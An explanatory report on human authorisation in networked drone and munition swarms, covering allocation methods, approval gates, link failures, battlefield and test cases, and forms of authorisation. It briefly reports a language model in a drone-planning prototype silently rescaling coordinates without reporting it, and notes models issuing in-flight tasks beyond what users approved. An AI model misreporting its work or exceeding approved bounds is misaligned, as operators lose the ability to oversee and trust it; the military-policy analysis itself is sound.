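| Contract net | Before the announcement or before the award | New targets only, or every award, including replacements | Managers announce lost tasks again to any machines still in reach |
| Agreement among equals | Before a task joins the shared list, or in each drone before it attacks | New targets only, or every attack | Drones go on swapping the tasks already on the list |
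| Local rules | At launch, at a change of behaviour, or in each drone before it attacks | The launch, the whole group, or every attack | Drones go on following their rules |

Early approval interrupts the group less, but it covers more that the person cannot foresee. In a contract net, for example, an officer who approves a target before the announcement does not need to act again if the first contractor fails. An officer who approves each award can see which drone will attack, but the bids go out of date while the officer decides. A drone that was two kilometres from the target when it bid may be five kilometres away by the time the officer answers.

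Southern's thesis gives rough figures for the delay. In earlier sessions with human operators, identifying a target took 6.8 seconds on average, reviewing a plan 5.2 and confirming a launch 4.0, or about 16 seconds in total. Some identifications took more than 20 seconds. These times are probably close to a minimum, because the target images were unambiguous, the software rejected wrong identifications, and operators never had a reason to refuse a launch. Deciding whether the people beside a truck are soldiers would take longer.

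The same delay can also cause more problems at one gate than at another. In Southern's simulation, a hostile target could escape before the armed drone reached it, and the system then cancelled the attack until a vehicle found the target again. This couldn't happen during the launch confirmation, because the armed drone was already watching the target. Delay at a late gate therefore loses fewer targets, but it keeps an armed drone waiting nearby, where an enemy could shoot it down in a real war.

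In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the system prompted operators to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The interval made no statistically detectable difference to how many hostile targets they destroyed. The experiment had nine operators with four vehicles each, and the targets moved along fixed paths and never shot back. The result suggests that requiring human approval can be practical in a slow search for vehicles, but it does not carry over to a ship under missile attack.

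Only those nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed new plans when the system prompted them. The others ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Since the vehicles kept working from the last approved list, an inattentive operator could not let new targets through by accident. But old tasks also stayed in force, including any that the operator would have removed after a proper review.

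### When links fail or the group splits

A drone that stops receiving messages from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or only lost its radio. Suppose that in the worked auction the enemy had jammed A's transmitter instead of shooting A down. A would continue to task 1, and B, which no longer receives A's bid, would go there too. If task 1 is an attack on a truck, the second drone may arrive just as people are helping those wounded in the first explosion. A gate on replacements could prevent this if the operator had a recent picture of the truck.

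If jamming or a hill blocks communication between two halves of the group, each half may act as though the other no longer existed. A successor can take over planning for one half while the original planner still runs the other, and both may assign attacks from the same list. With the bundle algorithm, each half can reach its own agreement, but the guarantee against duplicate assignments no longer holds across the whole group.

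A split can also cause the group to exceed limits that a person has set. Suppose an officer authorises twenty drones to make up to ten attacks in total, and the group splits into two halves of ten drones. If each half counts only the attacks reported to it, each could make ten attacks without exceeding the limit by its own count, for a total of twenty.

Designers can prevent this in two standard ways. They can divide the allowance before launch, for instance by giving ten of the drones permission for one attack each. The limit then holds however the group splits, but some permissions may belong to drones that have crashed or are nowhere near a target. Alternatively, they can program drones to stop attacking whenever they are in contact with half of the original group or less. Two separate parts can't both contain more than half, so at most one can continue. However, an enemy can then halt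 the attack by jamming the group or shooting down half of it.

The vehicles described by Cummings and colleagues can keep carrying out an approved plan after losing contact with the ground station, but a launch still needs the operator's approval. They can therefore continue searching and tracking while attacks are on hold. This works only if a drone treats the lack of an answer as a refusal. If it attacks after thirty seconds without an answer, an enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming the link.

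Southern simulated weaker networks by adding delays to messages and removing some links between vehicles. Searching got only slightly worse. Tracking and destroying targets got worse as the delays grew, especially when the vehicles had fewer links. This difference is partly because a vehicle can search alone, whereas the armed drone could attack only while another vehicle was also tracking the target. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning by the operator would help.

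Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked central, hierarchical and decentralised designs on predictability, ease of operator influence, resilience to damage, speed and sophistication. No design ranked best on every measure. A central planner is among the most predictable designs and the easiest place to add a human authorisation step, but a single hit can disable it. A military that expects heavy jamming therefore has good reason to choose the designs in which that step is hardest to add. It can avoid some of this conflict by mixing methods. For example, drones might divide approved targets among themselves without a leader, while only a person could add a target to the list.

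### Turning a commander's words into tasks

All of these methods need a set of tasks to divide. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". The commands that worked in tests were closer to "go to area B and look for red things", and someone still had to program what counted as a red thing. Engineers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn ordinary sentences into tasks that an allocation program can use.

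*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a small language model to interpret spoken commands and a separate planner to allocate the resulting work. Software transcribes the operator's speech, and the language model converts it into a record with four parts: an action from a list of 13, the drone or team that should perform it, any further details, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. None of the 13 actions involves a weapon. If the confidence score is high, the system acts at once. If it is lower, the system asks the operator to confirm or repeat the command. Critical commands, such as aborting the mission, always need confirmation.

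In tests with synthetic voices, the model got both the action and the addressee right in 70% of clean recordings and 63% of noisy ones. It chose the wrong addressee more often than the wrong action, partly because the transcription software confused "two" with "too" and "red" with "read". It also mixed up "abort", which makes a drone land or return, with "suspend", which leaves it hovering. With armed drones, that mistake could determine whether an attack ends or only pauses. The confirmation rule gives limited protection against such mistakes because the model scores its own confidence. If it gives a mistaken command a high score and the command isn't on the critical list, the command is sent without confirmation.

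*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a larger role. An operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", and the model marks up to 15 points on a map for as many as five drones to inspect. A fixed program then acts as a central planner, dividing the points among the drones to keep the longest route short. In a prototype, the model wrote the allocation program itself. The researchers switched to a fixed program after one model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route.

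In simulation, the drones found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the 11 failures, the model had placed no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. The operator can catch an error when the points appear on the map before departure or when the pictures come back. No human operators took part, so the study did not measure how often people would notice a mistake. On an armed mission, pictures that come back after the attack would be too late, so the operator could stop a mistaken attack only at the check before departure.

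In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model writes behaviour trees, which are branching scripts that determine what a robot does next. A separate program then checks them against a list of permitted behaviours. This is a modern version of the behaviour library. The check can block an action that nobody has approved, but not a permitted action in the wrong place.

A check before departure is also not enough if the model keeps working during the mission. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a language model runs entire simulated drone missions from goals that a user states in ordinary language. Planning tools and software limits on its actions made it much more reliable. But a model that can issue new tasks in flight can also go beyond what the user saw at the start, unless each new task has to stay within bounds that the model cannot change.

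The method has already been applied to armed systems. Scout AI (2026), a Californian company, presented software that turns a commander's stated objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot reports that in a demonstration each machine's AI agent issued further commands and that a drone struck an empty truck without real-time human intervention. The company's chief executive, quoted by New Atlas, says the software "keeps the human at the center", but supplying the objective, as the commander did, is very different from approving the strike.

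When an officer gives a short order such as "stop the supply trucks using the north road tonight", the model has to determine where the north road begins and ends, when the night is over, what a supply truck looks like, and whether "stop" means "destroy". Those choices make up much of the mission envelope, which a human is supposed to set, but an officer who approves only the original order leaves them to the model. The gate should therefore come after the model translates the order and before targets are allocated, and it should show the officer the area on a map, the target types, the time limit and the maximum number of attacks.

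## What tests and wars have shown so far

The US Air Force first dropped bombs that divide targets among themselves in December 2020, and Ukrainian forces began using drones with similar software in about 2024. Most public information about these systems comes from the laboratories and companies that built them. These developers usually describe the machines' cooperation at length and the human decision in a phrase, so working out who approved what takes some care.

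### Bombs that assigned their own targets

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, a type of glide bomb, in the first flight test of a US Air Force programme called Golden Horde. *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) gives the date as 13 December. Each bomb carried a radio, a processor with collaboration software, and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the technology and published an account of the test.

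The bombs made radio contact with each other, and their seekers detected a jammer. Before the flight, a mission planner had loaded a set of constraints, which AFRL calls rules of engagement. Under those rules the jammer was not the top priority, and the bombs' software chose the two highest-ranked targets. But the weapons' software had been loaded improperly, so its commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

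AFRL's lead investigator said he was "very pleased", which is fair for the radios and the ranking of targets, but neither bomb hit its intended target. The fallback also matters for any approval gate, because a glide bomb cannot circle or go home while an officer decides and must come down somewhere. A military that wanted a person to approve targets after release would need to give every bomb a harmless place to land in case the answer was no or never came. A cancellation sent by an officer through the same collaboration software that day would presumably have been lost too.

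The second test, on 19 February 2021, used four bombs. AFRL (2021) reported that engineers had by then corrected the fault and checked the new software in simulations with real hardware. The bombs identified a "pop-up" target, one that appears during the mission, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. People had approved the release, the constraints and a list of "plays", but had not assigned the bombs to their targets. A play is a set behaviour that a group of weapons can switch on or off when preset conditions hold.

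In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This time a ground station joined the network and sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. AFRL (2021) describes this as a message from outside the swarm that "directs the swarm to act on it". Two bombs made a synchronised attack on one location, and two others made a synchronised attack on separate targets.

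The message from the ground station is the clearest example of an attack order in the three tests, and it came from outside the group of weapons that people had released. A person at the station may well have chosen the new target, but the bombs would have responded the same way if a computer had chosen it. AFRL wanted the link so that future weapons could join Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

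AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and run only approved plays. The test in Directive 3000.09 is instead whether an operator selected the individual target or specific group. If the planner had loaded a list of particular targets and left the bombs to rank them, the label fits. The label fits much less well for the pop-up target, unless the planner had also selected that object. By AFRL's reasoning, almost any weapon with programmed limits would be semi-autonomous, including one that a commander sends to hit any tank in a province.

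None of this led directly to a weapon in service. AFRL said after the first test that it did not intend to put the technology into the Small Diameter Bomb, and it later cancelled planned flights with cooperating decoys. The work moved to Colosseum, a programme that tests networked weapons mainly through simulation.

### Carrying on without a radio link

Drones can stay in the air much longer than a falling bomb, so they have more time to lose contact with their operator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) for drones that lose contact. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones.

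A human mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. In some scenarios the aircraft then operated without GPS or communications with the commander. They shared what information they could, divided up the objectives, and searched for, located and engaged both planned targets and ones that appeared unexpectedly. The real aircraft were stand-ins for strike aircraft and the air defences were simulated, so this is evidence about the coordination software but not about whether weapons would hit their targets.

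In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft against virtual targets. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications down and GPS unavailable. It gave no count of targets missed or wrongly attacked over the four runs, so it is hard to know how well the aircraft did. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for.

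Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, a team of drones that loses contact can respond together to a target that nobody knew about when the link failed, so the commander cannot have approved that target. In the simulated system that Cummings and colleagues built, by contrast, no vehicle could launch a weapon until the operator confirmed the launch. CODE's designers could presumably have added the same restriction, as could the Navy, which was due to take over the software in 2019. But the drones would then have to hold their fire whenever they lost contact with the operator, which is theside of the problem DARPA built CODE to solve.

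### Ukraine's small swarms

Swarmer is a Ukrainian company whose software lets different kinds of drone work as a group. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, about a year before the Wall Street Journal reported on it in September 2025. They later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces an extract from the Journal's report, which draws on a Ukrainian officer and Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko. The officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. He said others had used it with as many as eight, and Kupriienko said the company had tested it with up to 25.

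In a common mission, a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide which of them will release its bombs and when. The software can adapt if a drone runs out of battery.

The phrase about the command could mean two different things. The operator may wait until the drone has found a trench, look at the picture and then order the attack. In that case a person selects the target, and the machines settle only the details. Or the operator may give a standing order at the start to attack any enemy position in the zone. Then the software's judgement that a line of dug earth was an occupied Russian trench would set off the bombing, which is the kind of chained decision that an approval gate is supposed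 to prevent.

Swarmer's statements support the first reading. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, the company says that human operators must authorise any attack. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), written from inside the company, adds that the software helps work out which drone is best placed, while the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. That would put human authorisation right before the attack.

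Other descriptions are looser. "You set the target and the drones do the rest", Kupriienko told the Journal, but drawing a zone on a map could also count as setting a target. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian defence site, the operator defines the mission and the target area, after which the drones coordinate parts of the attack "without a separate human command for every decision". Each of these descriptions may be accurate for some missions. Fink and Westlake mention that Ukrainian units have their own thresholds for how reliable information must be before a mission, and units may well differ in how they approve attacks too.

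The company's mission totals also need care, because they don't show how often drones chose among themselves which would attack. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko said Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software. Reaching that number would take 700 units that had each used it a hundred times, as the officer's had, so many of the operations were probably simpler than a swarm attack, such as a flight by one drone. A year later, Fink and Westlake wrote that the software had "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

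Kupriienko also told Defense One that the drones can exchange targets, choose the right payload for each one and confirm the damage. If so, they can pass many steps of the kill chain to one another. The officer's description of a trench attack covers only the route, the order and the timing. When Kupriienko spoke, Swarmer was still planning groups of hundreds of drones and joint attacks with robots that fire grenades. SAN notes that much smaller groups had trouble early on because the drones overloaded their network with messages to one another.

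Ukrainian units seem to want the software because it saves manpower. Kupriienko said it had cut the team for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns one operator to a raid by five bomber drones, also to save manpower.

### Russia's large salvos

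Russia's Shahed attack drones generally follow routes that people assigned to them before launch, according to an analysis by Militarnyi, and fly with decoys meant to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Journalists often call these raids swarms because hundreds of drones arrive together, but Militarnyi disputes the word. It found no public evidence that Shaheds allocate targets among themselves, take over the missions of drones that Ukraine has shot down, or reorganise a raid in flight. Some decoys may relay communications, which would be a step towards coordination but still far from directing other drones.

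Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was similar in this respect. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked strategic bomber bases with 117 small drones it had positioned deep inside Russia. The operation took 18 months to prepare, and humans planned the coordination.

A ban on one weapon directing another would therefore not affect the largest drone attacks of the war, though it might well apply to three drones over a trench. This isn't an argument against the ban, which is meant to protect human decisions, not limit the size of attacks. But the ban would do little for anyone mainly worried about huge drone raids, because militaries can carry those out with fixed routes and no machine direction.

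### One operator, several aircraft

The demand for fewer pilots per drone does not by itself determine who approves an attack. Ukraine's defence ministry already uses group control to carry cargo. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and steers by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

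Here the machines assign the flights and a person does the last step. This works for cargo because the drones can arrive one at a time. If five attack drones each needed three minutes of manual steering, the attack would take 15 minutes, and the enemy would use that time to hide or shoot back. Golden Horde's bombs were meant to strike together, and one person could not have steered them all by hand at once.

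The software company Auterion has demonstrated an approach that moves the human decision slightly earlier. A Bloomberg reporter watched the demonstration on a farm in Maryland, which InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts in Ukrainian. Five small quadcopters flew in formation towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator used the lead drone's camera image to select five patches of the tank, one for each drone, then lifted a red cover and pressed a single button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges, and one drone caught fire.

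The human decision was clearer in this demonstration than in any other recent one. The operator looked at a live picture and chose both the tank and the part of it that each drone would hit. The drones still had to follow the tank if it moved, but they did not choose what to attack. They would also have covered the distance in about ten seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. However, the scene was easy, with one large tank in an open field. An operator facing twenty vehicles on a busy road would need much longer to mark them, and if software suggested the marks, it would again be unclear whether the operator or the software was really choosing the targets.

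In January 2026 the Pentagon started a competition, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, to let one operator handle more varied groups of uncrewed vehicles. Industry teams have since demonstrated software that lets one person task and manage a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official who said in November that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Scout AI's chief executive used almost the same phrase, which could describe an operator who approves every attack or one who only launches the mission.

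The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly and fight alongside crewed fighters as their wingmen. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of one, a YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time. F-22s are to be the first aircraft to control the wingmen from the air, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). A person gave the command in the October test, so a ban on machines directing other weapons would allow it. The ban would matter more if the fighter's computer could send the wingman an attack order that the pilot had not seen.

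The wingmen have also started firing missiles. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the first launch of a real AMRAAM air-to-air missile by one of them in July. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that, in a later test over the Mojave Desert, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay at a "digital target". These launches show that the aircraft can carry out a command to fire. They are weak evidence about who or what would give the command in a war, and with a digital target there was no real aircraft for the software to mistake for an enemy. The wingmen had flown with crewed fighters by September, but trials of actual teamwork had yet to begin, according to *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick,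 2026).

### Other countries' programmes

SAN's article on Ukraine mentions that Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021. That was several years before Swarmer's first missions, which may be why analysts call Ukraine's attacks the first known *routine* use of swarms rather than the first use. SAN also lists China, Russia, France and South Korea as developing swarms. The existence of a programme is little evidence of whether its drones follow a shared plan or give each other orders, so it is not enough to place these four countries on the message ladder.

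European companies sell software similar to Swarmer's. Fink and Westlake name Altra, from the German company Helsing, and Nemyx, from Auterion, which tested it with a group of drones in Germany in December 2025. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in September 2026 a Swedish drone with NATO backing picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. The same drone chose the target and attacked it, so no machine directed another, and a state could ban chained decisions completely and still permit this weapon.

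### Which messages have appeared in combat

The table sorts the public evidence by the kind of message machines send each other. "Combat" here mostly means the war in Ukraine, and other militaries may have done more than they have disclosed.

| Message | In combat | In trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting data | Yes. Swarmer's reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers | Yes, including Golden Horde and CODE |
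| Cueing | Probably. The same drone leads bombers to a trench, but it is unclear whether they check it themselves | Yes. CODE aircraft shared information about new targets |
| Recommending | Yes, by Swarmer's account. The software suggests which drone should continue the mission | Yes. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability was built to do this |
| Assigning a task | Yes. Swarmer's drones settle which of them will bomb, and when | Yes. Golden Horde's bombs and CODE's aircraft divided targets |
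| Ordering an attack | Unclear. It depends on when Swarmer's operators approve the target | Yes. Golden Horde's bombs obeyed an order from a ground station |
| Changing the receiver's limits | No public case | No public case of a machine doing this on its own |

Assigning a task is the highest rung with good evidence from combat, since the Ukrainian officer and the company both describe it. But the drones may be assigning tasks by applying a shared rule, as in the auction without a manager, rather than by sending each other orders.

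It is unclear whether one machine has ordered another to attack in combat, because the sentence about Swarmer's operators is ambiguous. If the operators confirm each trench, any order between the drones only passes on a human decision, much as SAGE's steering commands did. If they give a standing order for a whole zone, Ukrainian drones have probably been making chained decisions to attack since about 2024, in groups of three to eight. Among the trials, Scout AI's demonstration comes closest to the case that worries supporters of a ban, because AI agents issued commands to other machines and the human gave only an objective.

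No public account describes a weapon that, by itself, widened the area or target types another weapon was allowed to attack. Golden Horde's bombs could switch plays on and off, but people had approved every play on the list. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing if this happened in a war, because the only visible sign would be an attack outside the original limits, and they would need to know those limits to recognise it.

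## What counts as human authorisation

An authorisation is a human decision that permits a stated action or set of actions within stated limits. When an operator marks a search zone for Swarmer's drones and gives them a standing command to attack, it is not obvious exactly what the operator has authorised. The command might cover one trench, or everything in the zone that the software classifies as a trench. It might lapse after an hour or still hold the next morning, and it might or might not let the reconnaissance drone call in a bomber from another unit. The strictness of a rule that requires authorisation before one weapon directs another therefore depends on the limits it requires people to state.

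### The parts of an authorisation

In the case of the truck, an officer would have to settle six things before the attack drone could go ahead.

| Part | What the officer settles | A possible answer for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Which person has authority over the weapon | The officer whose unit owns the attack drone |
| What the order permits | Targets, area, weapon and number of attacks | One attack on this truck, with a small warhead |
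| What the person must know | Evidence about the target, its surroundings and the weapon | Video less than a minute old, nobody near the truck, and a drone that can recognise this model |
| How long it lasts | When the permission expires | After ten minutes |
| Whether anyone can revoke it | Who can cancel, and until when | The officer, until five seconds before impact |
| How often machines may pass it on | Whether the receiver may hand the task to another machine | Once, to a drone in the same group |

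If the officer doesn't specify any one of these, a software setting determines it. For example, if an order has no expiry time, a drone could attack the truck the next day, when it is parked outside a clinic.

The authoriser's knowledge is the hardest part of authorisation for outsiders to check. Robert Work's 2021 principles for CNAS require anyone who authorises an autonomous weapon to have enough information about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians. An officer who has clear video of a truck but doesn't know that the drone's camera performs badly at dusk lacks necessary information about the weapon.

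An operator can use the right to revoke only with enough time and a working link. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) summarises talks among governments in which Human Rights Watch pointed out that a "kill switch" gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it.

Passing the permission on matters most when weapons direct one another. Suppose each drone that receives it may pass it to three others. If the officer lets it travel one step, it reaches four drones, including the first. Two steps bring the total to 13, and three bring it to 40. The number of permitted attacks also grows if machines copy the permission instead of dividing it. An allowance of two attacks, copied to 40 drones, becomes 80. A machine should therefore never be able to pass on more than it holds, and whatever it passes on should be deducted from its own allowance.

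### Five forms of approval

| Form | What a person approves | What happens if nobody answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every hand-over | Each message by which one machine directs another | The machines wait | Too many requests |
| Approval of every attack | Each attack, shortly before it happens | The weapon holds fire | Little time to judge |
| Veto window | Nothing, but a person may object | The attack goes ahead | Silence counts as consent |
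| Mission envelope | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Attacks inside the limits go ahead | The limits go out of date |
| Conditional orders | A set of "if this, then that" instructions | Attacks go ahead if the conditions hold | A machine judges whether they hold |

Requiring an officer to approve every hand-over would give people the most chances to catch a mistake. If the scout has labelled a school bus a military truck, an officer could reject the label before any attack drone moves. But most hand-overs involve no important decision, and an officer who has just approved forty route changes may not read the next request carefully.

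Requiring a person to approve every attack puts the human decision at the point where harm occurs, but how much this demands depends on what counts as one attack. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues (2026) that "individual attacks" is an unworkable unit. A weapon that splits into many warheads could make dozens of individual attacks, while in the law of war "attack" can also mean a larger concerted operation. A rule would have to define what counts as one attack, for instance an attack on one target or on one group of vehicles in one place.

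Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, propose that the form of authorisation should depend on the mission. By default, a person would have to choose the target, either unaided or from several that a program suggests. A person could instead approve a target the program has picked only in exceptional cases, such as when people mapped the targets in advance. The distinction matters because someone shown a single vehicle can just press "yes", whereas someone picking one vehicle out of three has to compare them.

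Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a human veto only for systems that defend places or vehicles with people in them, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Similarly, the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat swarming as a reason for tighter control, since it makes a weapon less predictable.

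Wood makes the best case for the mission envelope. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander can still use it responsibly by keeping it away from building sites, or by sending it to farmland only at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks may still be moving. The commander controls what the weapon can hit by choosing the place and time, even if nobody can contact it after launch. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct control over each attack would ban missile defences that armed forces have used for years.

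In the talks that Varella describes, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany agreed that direct control is not always necessary. Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage changes quickly. Each position seems right for some missions. The four countries' position seems to fit a weapon that operates for ten minutes over open sea, because a civilian has little time to arrive. Human Rights Watch's seems to fit one that operates for a month over a province, where some civilians will almost certainly arrive in that time.

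Wood's argument also depends on the commander knowing which weapon will do the searching. Suppose the anti-tank weapon runs low on fuel, and the network replaces it with one that can't tell a tank from a bus. The place and time are still inside the envelope, but the commander chose them to allow for the first weapon's weaknesses. An envelope for networked weapons therefore has to list the weapons, or at least what they must be able to recognise.

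### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more detailed kind of advance approval, called an advance control directive, for periods when nobody can intervene, perhaps because the machines act too fast or have lost radio contact. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide.

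The document would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for what and which records the weapon must keep. Before signing, the commander would rehearse in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down fast simulated engagements to examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stayed alert.

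A conditional order for the truck might read: "If the scout loses contact before midnight and a truck carrying a rocket launcher stops on this stretch of road, one drone may attack the truck, unless either drone detects a person on foot within 100 metres."

Devitt herself raises a serious objection. Patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s, and much evidence shows that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This makes the weapon more predictable, but the battlefield remains as unpredictable as before.

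In a hospital, a relative or doctor decides whether a patient's advance directive fits the case, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to make that judgement about its conditional orders. In a network, one machine may make it for the rest. If the scout reports that the conditions hold and the attack drone doesn't check, the scout has in effect given the order. Conditional orders are safer when the attacking weapon must confirm the conditions with its own sensors.

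### Work's case against approval at every step

Under Work's principles, only a human may decide to start a sequence of actions that could end in a death, and responsibility for that decision never passes to a machine. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapons may finish it unaided, within human-set limits on targets, area and time. Commanders must act if they find evidence that a weapon is not working as intended, and they must investigate any unintended attack on civilians.

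His main argument is the practical one about the CBU-105: nobody could approve 40 separate attacks in the seconds after it releases its skeets.

Work also thinks a blanket rule could make war less precise. A commander who had to supervise every step of a guided weapon might choose an unguided one instead, because nobody requires a gunner to be able to recall a shell. In the Second World War, half the bombs that US aircraft dropped over Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, and the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to make up for it. Guided weapons usually land within tens of feet of their targets.

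Human decisions are not reliably better either. Work cites an analysis which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the overloaded commanders of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

He can also cite American restraint over LOCAAS, a small weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognised. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let a person check the targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

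This is a strong case against requiring approval at *every* step, but a much weaker one against requiring it at one well-chosen step. Work himself accepts mid-sequence checkpoints, where a person reviews progress and decides whether to continue, when they are "feasible and valuable". He also hopes that better software will reduce mistaken identification, but that question remains unsettled. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early AI-assisted US targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Recorded harm rose when the technology arrived. This gives no support to the idea that machine help makes human checks less necessary, though it doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

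### When the sequence recruits new weapons

All 40 skeets were inside the dispenser when it left the aircraft. The crew could know how many there were, what they would attack and roughly where they would fall. A network can add weapons after a person starts the sequence, which makes it much less clear that the result is still the sequence that person began.

Suppose an officer sends a scout and two attack drones against a column of three trucks. The scout finds five, and the network brings in a Navy munition already circling nearby. The officer did decide to attack trucks on this road, but had never heard of the munition, which a sailor had launched without knowing about the trucks.

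Work's principles suggest that a new decision is needed here. He requires the person who authorises an attack to understand the weapon's performance, which the officer cannot do for a weapon that joins later. He also wants the attack to be tied directly to a deliberate human decision, and each machine that passes the task on makes that link less direct. If the munition's attack is a new sequence, only a human may start it. Work expects future weapons to coordinate their strikes after launch, but his principles don't cover weapons that join an attack they weren't launched for.

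One could reply that the whole network is the weapon, and bringing in the munition is just a step inside it. CSIS wants militaries to treat the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. But under Work's principles, that view could let one decision cover every weapon the network can reach. It would also widen the area and lengthen the mission, the factors that worried the Pentagon about LOCAAS.

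A workable compromise is to let the officer approve reserves at the start. The order might name the two drones, list four others that may replace them, and cap the total at three attacks. Replacing a crashed drone would then need no further approval, but the Navy munition and the two extra trucks would still need it.

### How many requests people can handle

Suppose a network makes five attacks a minute, and each attack involves four hand-overs between machines. If humans must approve every hand-over, they receive twenty requests a minute. At 15 seconds per request, this takes at least five approvers working constantly. Fifteen seconds is close to the total time that Southern's operators took under easy conditions.

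Five people would not be enough in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly. Whenever several came at once, a backlog would form, and nobody would have spare time to clear it. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine seconds with six approvers and about two seconds with seven. Coordinated attacks would cause longer waits. If fifty drones reached their targets together, five approvers would need two and a half minutes to answer all fifty requests.

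Approving only the attacks would cut the load to five requests a minute, which two people could handle on average. A mission envelope needs one decision before launch. The form of authorisation therefore greatly affects how many approvers are needed. When there are several, each sees only part of what is happening, so two of them might separately approve attacks on the only two bridges that lead to a hospital.

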